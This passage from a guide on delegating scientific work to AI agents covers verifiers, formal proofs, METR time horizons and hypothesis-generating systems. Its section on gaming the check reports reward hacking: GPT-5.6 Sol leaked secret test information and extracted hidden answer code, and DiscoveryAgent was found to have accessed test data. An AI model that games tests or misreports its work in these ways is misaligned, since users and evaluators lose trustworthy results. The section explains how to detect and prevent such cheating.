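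Models had already scored higher than humans on LAB-Bench's multiple-choice cloning questions, though Laurent and colleagues warn that the human baseline has weaknesses. Designing a complete procedure was harder. Code and search tools improved the results substantially, but models did very poorly when they had to retrieve the DNA sequences themselves. These results support King's view that a protocol can look complete and still fail, but 14 tasks are too few to estimate how often this happens. A simulation also can't detect contaminated cells or an enzyme that has lost its activity.

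One cause of failure is miscopying DNA sequences, which is easy to avoid by keeping the sequences in files and letting ordinary DNA software handle them. Sequences in these tasks often have 3,000 letters or more, and a single wrong letter can ruin a gene. A model that copied each letter with 99.9% accuracy would have about a 5% chance (0.999^3000) of copying 3,000 letters without a mistake. In *LABBench2*, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did better on cloning when they had tools and received the sequences as files instead of as text in the prompt.

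Robots can run experiments designed by AI. Briefly's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks show how AI can accelerate scientific discovery* summarises a project in which GPT-5 designed experiments for making a fluorescent protein outside living cells, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran them. The protein's glow clearly signalled success, and GPT-5 could use the results to design the next round. Few laboratories have such equipment, and many experiments lack such a simple signal.

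A scientist without a robot can simulate the cloning steps in DNA software, compare temperatures and quantities with the manufacturer's instructions, then do a small trial run. The trial should include DNA that the laboratory has already inserted successfully. If that DNA fails too, the likely cause is the materials or the technique. If only the new DNA fails, the AI's design is the first thing to check.

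## Delegating code, analysis and proofs that can be checked

Testing an AI's design in the laboratory takes days, and a failed trial can have several causes. A computer can check a program or a formal proof much faster, and can repeat the check after every change the agent makes. This is a major reason agents are better at coding and mathematics than at most other research tasks.

### What a verifier makes possible

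With a verifier, an agent can try many solutions and keep one that works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that solves a problem 5% of the time would have a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts, and a verifier would identify any correct answers. Without a verifier, the user would have 50 answers, perhaps two or three correct, and would have to work out which.

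The real gain from retrying is smaller, because attempts at the same problem tend to fail for the same reason. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 software tasks, with several runs per task. If the runs had been independent, a model would have passed every run of a task or failed every run in about 60% of cases. The observed figure was 83%. Retrying therefore helps mainly with problems that the model sometimes solves.

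Many verifiers give a score rather than a pass or fail, which lets the agent build on its best attempt so far. Developers can use these scores for reinforcement learning, since a software test can grade every attempt with little effort. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can easily check the answers. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no external tools. This may be because developers have not focused their training on that setup, but Epoch AI also had too little early data to be sure.

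### A proof that a computer checked

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2. If true, this would give the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved it every year and are almost always wrong.

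On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He released 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Alpöge gave Claude expert guidance over months of repeated work. He says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him. Torres notes that Quanta Magazine contrasted this process with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof therefore doesn't show what Claude would have achieved without an expert's guidance.

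A day after the release, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of formal mathematics, certified the proof. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
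4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof itself.

The first check requires a person to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, because Lean would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. The other three checks let people trust a proof that nobody has read in full.

A 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by hand by Alessandro Masullo, appeared on the same day. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, but they had to look for the errors, whereas a Lean proof with a gap would not compile. But Lean's checks don't show why the hypothesis is true, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas from the proof will take years. A much shorter version of the Lean proof, with 76,000 lines, appeared on 25 November, and checks by the mathematician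 Michael Rubinstein confirmed it too.

### Searching over programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, searches for better programs. The user supplies a starting program and a function that scores each version. A language model proposes changes, and software runs, scores and stores each new version. The next prompt includes some of the best versions, which the model can combine or extend. The cycle can repeat thousands of times without anyone reading the code.

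One of its results was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Strassen's 1969 method twice. Anyone can confirm that the method is correct by expanding the algebra, and the number of failed programs that came before it doesn't affect that check.

Google's ERA uses a similar search to write scientific software, but its scores are less conclusive. In 2025, Google reported that ERA had written 14 models that forecast US Covid-19 hospital admissions better than the official combined forecast. A forecasting program can score well on past data partly by luck, and a long search tends to select programs that did. Suppose 100 programs all have a true average error of 10, and chance moves each measured error up or down by about 1 (one standard deviation). The best of the 100 would appear to have an error of about 7.5, but its error on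 new data would be about 10.

A scientist who wants to use such a search therefore needs two datasets, one for the search and another to score the winner.

### Reproducing a published analysis

When an agent reruns the analysis in a paper, its results can be checked against the published numbers. CORE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, gives an agent a paper's code and data and requires it to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the benchmark's own scaffold and 78% in Claude Code. The second score rose to 95% after the benchmark's makers corrected the grading by hand, so most of the apparent failures in Claude Code were grading errors.

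Reproduction is a good task to delegate because most of the work is tedious, such as finding old versions of packages, fixing file paths and reading error messages. But reproducing a result doesn't prove that the original analysis was sound. If the original code should have adjusted for income but didn't, a perfect reproduction will contain the same error.

The agent's job is harder when the paper comes without code, because it has to write the analysis from the methods section, which usually leaves some choices open. If the agent knows the answer should be 0.80, it can keep changing how it defines a hot day until it gets 0.80, and the match will mean very little. It is better to remove the results from the agent's copy of the paper and compare the numbers only after it has finished. A mismatch may then reveal a choice that the paper didn't mention.

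### How long a task an agent can complete

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses tasks with automatic checks to measure a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take to do it, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. In the suite that METR used until recently, 29% of the 228 tasks had no usable timings, so an expert's estimate had to do. The model then attempts each task several times, and software marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. METR fits this curve to the results:

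p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The fitting software looks for the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones, so that one kind of task doesn't dominate.

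For a task as long as the horizon, t = h, the exponent is zero and the chance is 1/2. An 80% chance requires β(log₂ h − log₂ t) to equal ln 4, or about 1.39. With h = 27 hours and an illustrative slope of 0.6,

t = 27 / 2^(1.39/0.6) ≈ 5.4 hours

On the same curve, the 90% horizon is about two hours and the 99% horizon about eight minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks. Still, the calculation suggests that a scientist who needs a reliable result and can't check it should delegate tasks much shorter than the headline horizon.

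*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase per year. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. They remain weaker where success depends on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Earlier in November, METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as "a substantial step above" Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks.

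METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several misreadings of time horizons. A 27-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them separately.

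The people whose work METR times are also new to the project. The epidemiologist might clean her ambulance records in an hour because she knows how the service logs its calls, while a newcomer might need five hours. The five hours is the figure to compare with a time horizon.

A 50% success rate can include some tasks that a model always completes and others that it always fails. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

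### How much to trust the number

METR's curve assumes that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026, using METR's data up to May. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve fitted to the data.

The flexible curve was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. In that range, longer tasks were barely harder for AI than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The new method was also better at predicting results on unseen tasks.

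The corrections mainly affect the history of the trend. They are largest for models from around the GPT-4 period, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, while the old and new curves almost coincide for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. More importantly, they warn that the relationship may not stay straight beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks they studied.

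*BRIDGE* (2026) fitted a straight line to METR's tasks and found that the time humans take explained 81% of the variation in difficulty. That supports using human time as a rough guide, but a line can fit well overall even when the range includes such a flat stretch.

Other choices can shift a strong model's horizon considerably. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) includes an example in which better performance shortened the horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on the older suite. When the analyst changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, this horizon fell to nine hours. The model's few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

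The choice of tasks matters more, and often makes the horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. METR also estimates that about a fifth of individual timings are off by more than a factor of three.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis handles human times. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the growth rate stays the same. The data couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that could change the rate.

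Extending the measurement with 50 new 32-hour tasks, and timing two people on each, would take more than 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*.

### When the agent games the check

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task does not permit. For example, an agent told to make a program run faster might move slow steps outside the timed part of the code. The measured time would fall, but the user would wait just as long.

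Cheating can make a model's time horizon almost meaningless. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its older suite, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

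| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the last figure is at least nine times the length of the longest task. With cheating counted as success, too few failures remained on long tasks to lower the curve, and the formula extrapolated far beyond the data. Excluding the cheating runs removed all results for several of the most informative long tasks.

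METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, which gives the 11.3-hour figure, but METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. This one could be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. It is still the most relevant figure for users, because a run that cheats doesn't produce the work they asked for.

Detecting cheating takes effort. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. It suspects that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, so it is worth telling the agent that it isn't allowed to edit the tests or look for the answer. It is safer, though, to put the tests where the agent can't reach them.

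### Code that runs and does the wrong analysis

An honest agent can also pass every test and give the wrong answer. Suppose the epidemiologist asks for the effect of shade on ambulance calls, adjusted for income. These invented data show what her city might look like:

| Districts | Streets | Residents | Calls | Calls per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer | Shaded | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
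| Poorer | Unshaded | 40,000 | 400 | 10 |
| Richer | Shaded | 40,000 | 200 | 5 |
| Richer | Unshaded | 10,000 | 50 | 5 |

Within each kind of district, shaded and unshaded streets have the same rate of calls, so shade makes no difference and the correct rate ratio is 1. An analysis that ignores income, however, compares 300 calls among 50,000 residents of shaded streets with 450 among 50,000 residents of unshaded streets. The ratio is then 0.67, and shade seems to prevent a third of the calls.

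Suppose the income file writes district names in capitals and the ambulance file doesn't. The agent's code tries to match the two, finds no matches, and fills every gap with the city's average income. Adjusting for an income that is the same in every district leaves the rate ratio unchanged, but the code runs without an error and prints "rate ratio adjusted for income: 0.67".

Ordinary software tests would probably miss this. They might confirm that the code reads both files and returns a positive number. Holding back a summer of data wouldn't help either, because shade and income are correlated in that summer too, and the ratio would again come out near 0.67.

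### Writing the check first

The epidemiologist can catch this error with a test she writes before she delegates the work. She makes a small artificial dataset from the table above, where the correct answer is 1, and requires the code to return 1. She then makes a second dataset with 20% fewer calls on shaded streets (80 and 160 instead of 100 and 200), where the answer should be 0.8. She needs the second dataset because code that always returned 1 would pass the first test.

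The artificial files should have the same quirks as the real ones, including the capital letters, or the test will miss the matching error. She should also run an unadjusted analysis on the first dataset to check that it fails. She should write all this before seeing any results, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whichever test her preferred answer passes. She can show the agent the first dataset and keep the second to herself.

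Held-out data also protect against false positives that come from trying many analyses. If shade has no effect and the agent tries 40 independent versions of the analysis overnight, the chance that at least one is statistically significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Versions that share the same data aren't independent, so the true chance is lower, but it is still likely to be well above 5%. She could give the agent four of her five summers, let it settle on one version, and run that version once on the fifth. If she keeps going back to the fifth summer after each disappointing result, she is using it to choose the analysis, so it no longer provides an independent test.

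The data from this fifth summer has to stay off the agent's computer, because an agent that can open the file may use it by accident, for example when it loads every file in a folder.

She still has to check the method when the score is good. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. She doesn't have to read every line of code, and can start by asking for the number of records after each step, which would reveal a matching step that linked none of her districts to an income. She can then read the few lines that define a hot day, assign shade to an address and adjust for income, and search the code for numbers typed in by hand. The agent should also list every version it ran, including those it rejected, so that she knows whether 0.67 was the only estimate or the best of 40.

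## Generating hypotheses for scientists to test

The epidemiologist could write a test for her analysis code because she knew what the code had to calculate. She has no such test for a new hypothesis, such as that street trees prevent ambulance calls mainly by keeping bedrooms cooler at night. Checking that would take new data and perhaps a summer, so a system that suggests hypotheses is only useful if the few she has time to test are good.

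### How Google's Co-Scientist ranks ideas

Co-Scientist starts from a research goal that a scientist supplies. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a supervisor agent that breaks the goal into steps and coordinates six other agents, all using the Gemini model:

1. The generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses.
2. The proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, so that the system doesn't explore twenty versions of one idea.
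3. The reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty.
4. The ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, partly through simulated debates, and picks a winner each time.
5. The evolution agent combines and refines the hypotheses that rank highest.
6. The meta-review agent looks for lessons in the debates, passes them back to the system and writes the final proposal.

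The refined hypotheses enter the tournament too, and the cycle repeats. Most of the computation goes into checking claims against papers and databases.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected chance that A wins is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the comparison, A's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much ratings can change. Suppose A has 1,200 points, B has 1,400 and K is 32. A has a 24% chance of winning, so E is 0.24. If A wins, it gains about 24 points. B would have gained only about 8 for winning, because it was expected to win. These ratings let the system rank many hypotheses without comparing every pair.

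A high rating means that a language model ranked the hypothesis above the others, so one hypothesis will come first even if all of them are wrong.

### What the laboratory tests of Co-Scientist showed

Nature published papers on Co-Scientist and Robin on 19 May 2026. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the version in the Co-Scientist paper used Gemini 2.0, which is now an old model. It proposed drugs and drug combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and some looked promising in cell-line experiments. It also suggested new drug targets for liver fibrosis. People had chosen both diseases, and the treatments still need animal studies and clinical trials. Many compounds that kill cancer cells in a dish turn out to be too toxic or too weak in patients.

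Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) points out that both Nature papers present only biological data and mostly simple hypotheses, of the form "this drug will work for that disease". Some of Co-Scientist's other suggestions are less obvious. The company Dewpoint Therapeutics was looking for ways to dissolve certain droplet-like clusters of molecules in cells. 张 reports that Co-Scientist instead proposed gluing the clusters together, which might stop the cell from reading the cancer gene MYC. The researchers found the idea attractive, but their opinion is not experimental evidence that it works.

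Schmidgall and colleagues connected Co-Scientist to a partly automated chemical reactor (*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, August 2026). Co-Scientist designed a safe way to make MXenes, a family of extremely thin materials. The reactor produced a layered material with important structural similarities to MXenes, which is encouraging but not quite the same as making one.

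### The bacterial DNA case

The best-known test of Co-Scientist used a question whose answer researchers had found but not yet published. José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria. These pieces build their own protein shells, but they lack the tail that a virus uses to attach to a bacterium and inject its DNA. The researchers wanted to know how nearly identical pieces had reached very different species. After years of experiments, they had found that the pieces use tails from several kinds of virus, and that different tails let them enter different bacteria.

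In 2025 they gave Co-Scientist the question but withheld their unpublished results. After about two days, it had produced an explanation that largely matched theirs. Penadés told the BBC that this was the top hypothesis of five, that the other four also made sense, and that one of those four had never occurred to his group. Zhang reports that Costa compared research to a 100-metre race in which an AI assistant lets the scientist start at the 30-metre mark.

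In March 2025, New Scientist reported that Co-Scientist had also been given a 2023 paper by the same group. The paper's title already stated that these pieces of DNA steal virus tails to spread. The group then believed that the tail had to come from a virus infecting the same cell, and only later discovered that the DNA could also pick up loose tails outside it. New Scientist suggested that Co-Scientist may have got the right answer because it overlooked this supposed limitation, which had misled the researchers. Penadés agreed that all the information had been published, but separately, and credited the system with putting it together.

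Both accounts can be true. Co-Scientist didn't have the answer, but it had a paper about one step away from it. Taking that step in two days would have been valuable to the group a few years earlier. However, we can infer little from this case about how Co-Scientist would do on a problem where nobody has published such a paper.

A single question also can't provide a success rate. A better test would collect perhaps fifty unpublished findings from different laboratories and count how often the top hypothesis was right, with and without each group's earlier papers.

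### Robin and the search for an eye drug

In the tests of Co-Scientist published in Nature, people analysed the experiments. Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, does this analysis itself and uses the results to propose the next hypotheses. The original 2025 report, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues' *Robin*, describes its use in a search for drugs against dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

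After people chose the disease, Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten possible mechanisms, each with a laboratory test. An LLM judge ranked these in a tournament, and the winning idea was to help certain cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs. The judge ranked these in a second tournament, comparing 300 of the 435 possible pairs.

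When FutureHouse checked this judge against human experts, an average of 7.25 of the judge's top ten hypotheses were also in the experts' top ten, more than twice what chance would give. The judge made the same choice 88% of the time when given the same pair again, compared with 61% for the experts, but it could still be repeating the same mistakes.

The researchers tested the top five candidates. Robin had suggested measuring how well the cells swallowed fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads instead because they were available. One drug, Y-27632, increased the cells' uptake of beads. It was a sensible but unsurprising candidate, since a paper in Robin's literature search had already reported the effect in retinal cells from human donors.

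Robin then recommended measuring which genes the drug switched on, and later proposed more drugs. The researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug that works the same way as Y-27632. Robin's analysis agent found that ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold, but a person who analysed the same data found a 1.75-fold increase.

Both analyses showed an improvement, but the increase was 650% in one and 75% in the other. Ghareeb and colleagues describe the two methods as similar, except that the person also subtracted a background signal, which turned out to be minimal and so doesn't explain the gap. The gap may come from the choice of which cells to count, which they say varies between analysts and between runs of the agent.

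The comparison between the two drugs is also uncertain. The researchers used ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632, so the higher dose might explain ripasudil's better result. Ghareeb and colleagues say that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure.

The Nature version makes more modest claims than the 2025 report. The report announced "a novel treatment", while the Nature abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026), refers to "promising therapeutic candidates". The newer version also adds a test in retinal cells taken directly from people, according to a note by the lead researcher (Ghareeb, 2026, *Robin*). There is still no evidence that ripasudil helps patients with this disease.

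Robin was also less flexible than the word "agent" suggests. It called its tools in the same order so consistently that the developers replaced the agent with a fixed sequence of steps. Its data analysis relied heavily on prompts from specialists.

### Kosmos starts from a dataset

Kosmos, from FutureHouse's commercial spin-off Edison Scientific, looks for hypotheses in existing data. A scientist supplies a dataset and a broad objective. In each cycle, Kosmos runs up to ten data-analysis and literature-search tasks in parallel and adds summaries of the results to a shared record, which its developers call a world model. It uses this record to choose the next tasks. A run lasts up to 12 hours and ends with three or four reports, in which every statement links to code or a paper.

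In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) measured the reports' accuracy by asking scientists to check 102 statements from three reports without seeing the original code or citations. The scientists confirmed 79.4% of the statements. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages, and the ranges show the uncertainty from such small samples.

| Type of statement | Confirmed | Implied count | 95% range |
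|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | 74–92% |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | 64–92% |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | 36–77% |

Kosmos was least accurate at explaining what its results meant, which is the main task in generating hypotheses. A typical finding in its reports rests on 25 claims, so at 79.4% accuracy, about five of them would be wrong.

Mitchener and colleagues think the weakness comes from treating statistically significant results as scientifically important. One of the findings they highlight shows how easily this can happen. Kosmos checked whether any of 12 proteins that switch genes on or off was known to control a group of five genes near a diabetes-related DNA variant. It found one match, with p = 0.042. With 12 independent tests and no real effect, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 46%, so this result is weak unless the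 p-value was corrected for the number of tests. Other datasets supported a role for one of the five genes in diabetes, but they don't confirm that this protein controls it.

Of the seven findings the team highlights, three reproduced results people had already obtained. In one, Kosmos analysed data from the brains of cooled mice and reached the same explanation as a study that was unpublished at the time. The other four were new in some way. For example, Kosmos suggested that ageing neurons in one brain region lose the proteins that keep an "eat me" signal off their surface. The researchers saw the same pattern in a second mouse dataset and a similar one in human data. These are correlations, though, and no experiment tested whether losing the proteins makes the neurons vulnerable.

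A Stanford geneticist gave Kosmos a dataset with 30 million rows. 张 reports that the system at first ignored a column that distinguished two kinds of DNA region. After she corrected it, Kosmos found a feature of cancer cells that nobody had noticed. Without the correction, she would probably have received a report that mixed the two kinds of region together, even though every statement in it could have linked to working code.

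Users couldn't correct the 2025 version of Kosmos during a run. It was also sensitive to how they phrased the objective, and repeated runs could lead to different discoveries. In May 2026, White, Skarlinski and colleagues wrote in *How We Built Kosmos* that the system had improved and now felt like "a competent colleague". The accuracy figures above are for the 2025 version.

### The disputed enzyme system

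On 23 September 2026, Anthropic credited Claude with discovering a previously unknown enzyme system in bacteriophages, the viruses that attack bacteria. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that researchers had prompted about 950 agents to search a huge DNA database. The enzymes belong to a family that copies RNA into DNA. They sit near repeated stretches of DNA, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known gene-editing tool. Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do. *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the company as saying that Claude worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

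Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that this was "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work. Bot Mutiny reports that the team had studied the enzymes for four years and had shared its research with Claude while using it. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. According to CNN, he thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

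Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to a New York Times article that The Irish Times also ran as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

If Anthropic's reply is correct, the Copenhagen team's ideas didn't reach Claude by the most obvious route. But the reply doesn't address Mestre's point about guidance. Agents told to look for anything unusual in viral DNA would have to make nearly all of the discovery themselves, whereas telling them to look for this family of enzymes next to repeated DNA would give away much of it. Outsiders would need the full prompts and logs to tell which was closer to the actual instructions.

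They could also repeat the search using the same prompts and a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team first used Claude. That model's training data could not have included the team's conversations, so if it found the same enzymes, coincidence would be more plausible. Two groups that search similar DNA databases for similar patterns may well find the same thing.

Credit would still be hard to assign. Scientists usually give priority to whoever publishes first, but the Copenhagen team can reasonably say that it knew about the enzymes for years. No literature search could have revealed that, because the work was unpublished. A team in this position can at least protect itself by posting a dated preprint and by checking how an AI provider handles conversations before uploading unpublished data.

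### What happens when people carry out the ideas

The cases so far are successes that developers chose to publish, so they don't show how AI ideas compare with human ones on average. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, an August 2026 review (Zitnik, 2026), calls the evidence for the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal".

The best controlled comparison of human and AI research ideas comes from language-processing research. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers to write ideas and to review human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI ideas more novel but slightly less feasible.

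In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers tested whether the AI ideas kept this advantage in practice. They randomly assigned human and AI ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying out one idea and wrote a short paper on the results. Other experts reviewed the papers blind. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, including on novelty and effectiveness. This erased the AI ideas' lead, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

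A reviewer can tell from a proposal whether an idea is unusual, but not whether the effect is real or whether a simple existing method works just as well. A system that learns to write proposals reviewers like may therefore produce more appealing ideas that are no more likely to be correct or useful. The tournaments in Co-Scientist and Robin carry the same risk because their judges also see only the proposal.

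The study was limited to ideas from a 2024 model in one field, where experiments are mostly code. Current models may well do better, but Kong and colleagues still conclude in their 2026 survey that AI ideas often get worse once somebody implements them, and that leading models don't judge novelty reliably. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) add in *DiscoveryAgent* that models tend to produce very similar ideas when asked repeatedly, so a list of 100 hypotheses may contain far fewer distinct ones.

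### What steering adds

DiscoveryAgent, a system from Stanford and several partner institutions, lets a scientist choose which hypothesis its agents investigate next. In each round, the agents investigate one hypothesis, update a summary of their findings and propose several hypotheses for the next round. The scientist selects or edits one of these, or writes her own. Before deciding, she can question an audit agent that has access to all the code, data and logs.

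Queen and colleagues tested DiscoveryAgent on predicting how changes in a protein affect its function. With an expert steering it, DiscoveryAgent produced a model that beat all but one of 106 published alternatives. That model also did better than the one DiscoveryAgent produced alone. This suggests steering helps, but the comparison covers one task and a single autonomous run, so some of the difference could be luck.

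On another task, classifying variable stars, the system chose its own hypotheses and still came first, with 86.2% accuracy against 85.1% for Kosmos, a difference that could be due to chance. Both tasks have an automatic score. Steering should matter more on tasks where agents have no score to check whether they are going in a useful direction, but its benefit is also hardest to measure on those tasks.

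The evidence for auditing is stronger. Queen and colleagues planted errors in research records and asked people to find them. People with an audit agent reported planted errors at nine times the rate of people with only the paper and code. Audit agents also found that DiscoveryAgent had gained access to test data while building a model. The team went back to an earlier checkpoint, blocked the access and repeated the work.

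OpenScientist, an open-source system, gives the scientist the more familiar role of defining the question and assessing the answer. In *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026), specialists evaluated it on five biomedical problems. For one of these, it built a model that predicts survival from proteins in the blood, and the model also worked on a group of patients whose data the system had not seen. That result supports the prediction more convincingly than a high rating from an LLM judge would, but it doesn't support any particular explanation of why those proteins matter.

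### What to give the system, and how to check that an idea is new

Co-Scientist could suggest a mechanism for the spread of bacterial DNA because Penadés and Costa asked a narrow question about a real puzzle. A prompt like "Find something interesting about trees and health" would probably produce ideas the epidemiologist has already read. She would do better to describe an observation she can't explain, for example that shaded streets in her city have fewer calls at night but not in the afternoon.

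She should also give the system relevant information that hasn't been published, such as that the ambulance service sometimes logs the nearest junction instead of the patient's address, or that she has already ruled out air conditioning as an explanation. She should describe each column in her data and ask for a list of the columns the system didn't use. That list might have revealed the mistake in the Kosmos case before the scientist read the report.

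Finally, the scientist has to decide which hypothesis to test and what result would count against it. If she asks the system to state both before giving it her data, a disappointing result will be harder to explain away.

To check novelty, she can split the hypothesis into its separate links and search for each in the field most likely to have studied it. For the idea about cooler bedrooms, the search might look like this:

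| Claim | Where to look | Terms to try |
|---|---|---|
| Trees keep bedrooms cooler at night | Building science | vegetation shading, indoor overheating |
| Hot bedrooms lead to more ambulance calls | Epidemiology, emergency medicine | night-time temperature, heat illness |
| Trees reduce calls by cooling bedrooms | Public health, urban forestry | canopy cover, mediation analysis |

If she finds papers for the first two claims but none for the third, only the combination is new, and she should say so. It may still be worth testing, as ripasudil was. She should start her search with the papers the system read, because they may contain most of the answer, as the 2023 paper on virus tails did. Preprints, theses, patents and trial registers are also worth searching.

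A model can help by identifying the closest earlier study and exactly what it left open. The researcher should then check the study itself, since models both understate and overstate novelty. In Zyskind's test they made unstudied questions sound partly answered, while a model used to generate ideas is likely to present them as new. Even a careful search can miss half of the relevant papers, and no search will find another group's unpublished work, so it is also worth asking two or three specialists whether they know of anyone working on the question. If they don't, the researcher can report in her paper that she found no earlier study and list the databases and dates she searched.

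## Choosing experiments and interpreting their results

Suppose the epidemiologist finds no earlier study of whether street trees prevent ambulance calls by cooling bedrooms. She still has to decide whether the question is worth spending her summer on, which measurements would answer it, and what to conclude from them. The ability to make these decisions well is called research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides it into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results.

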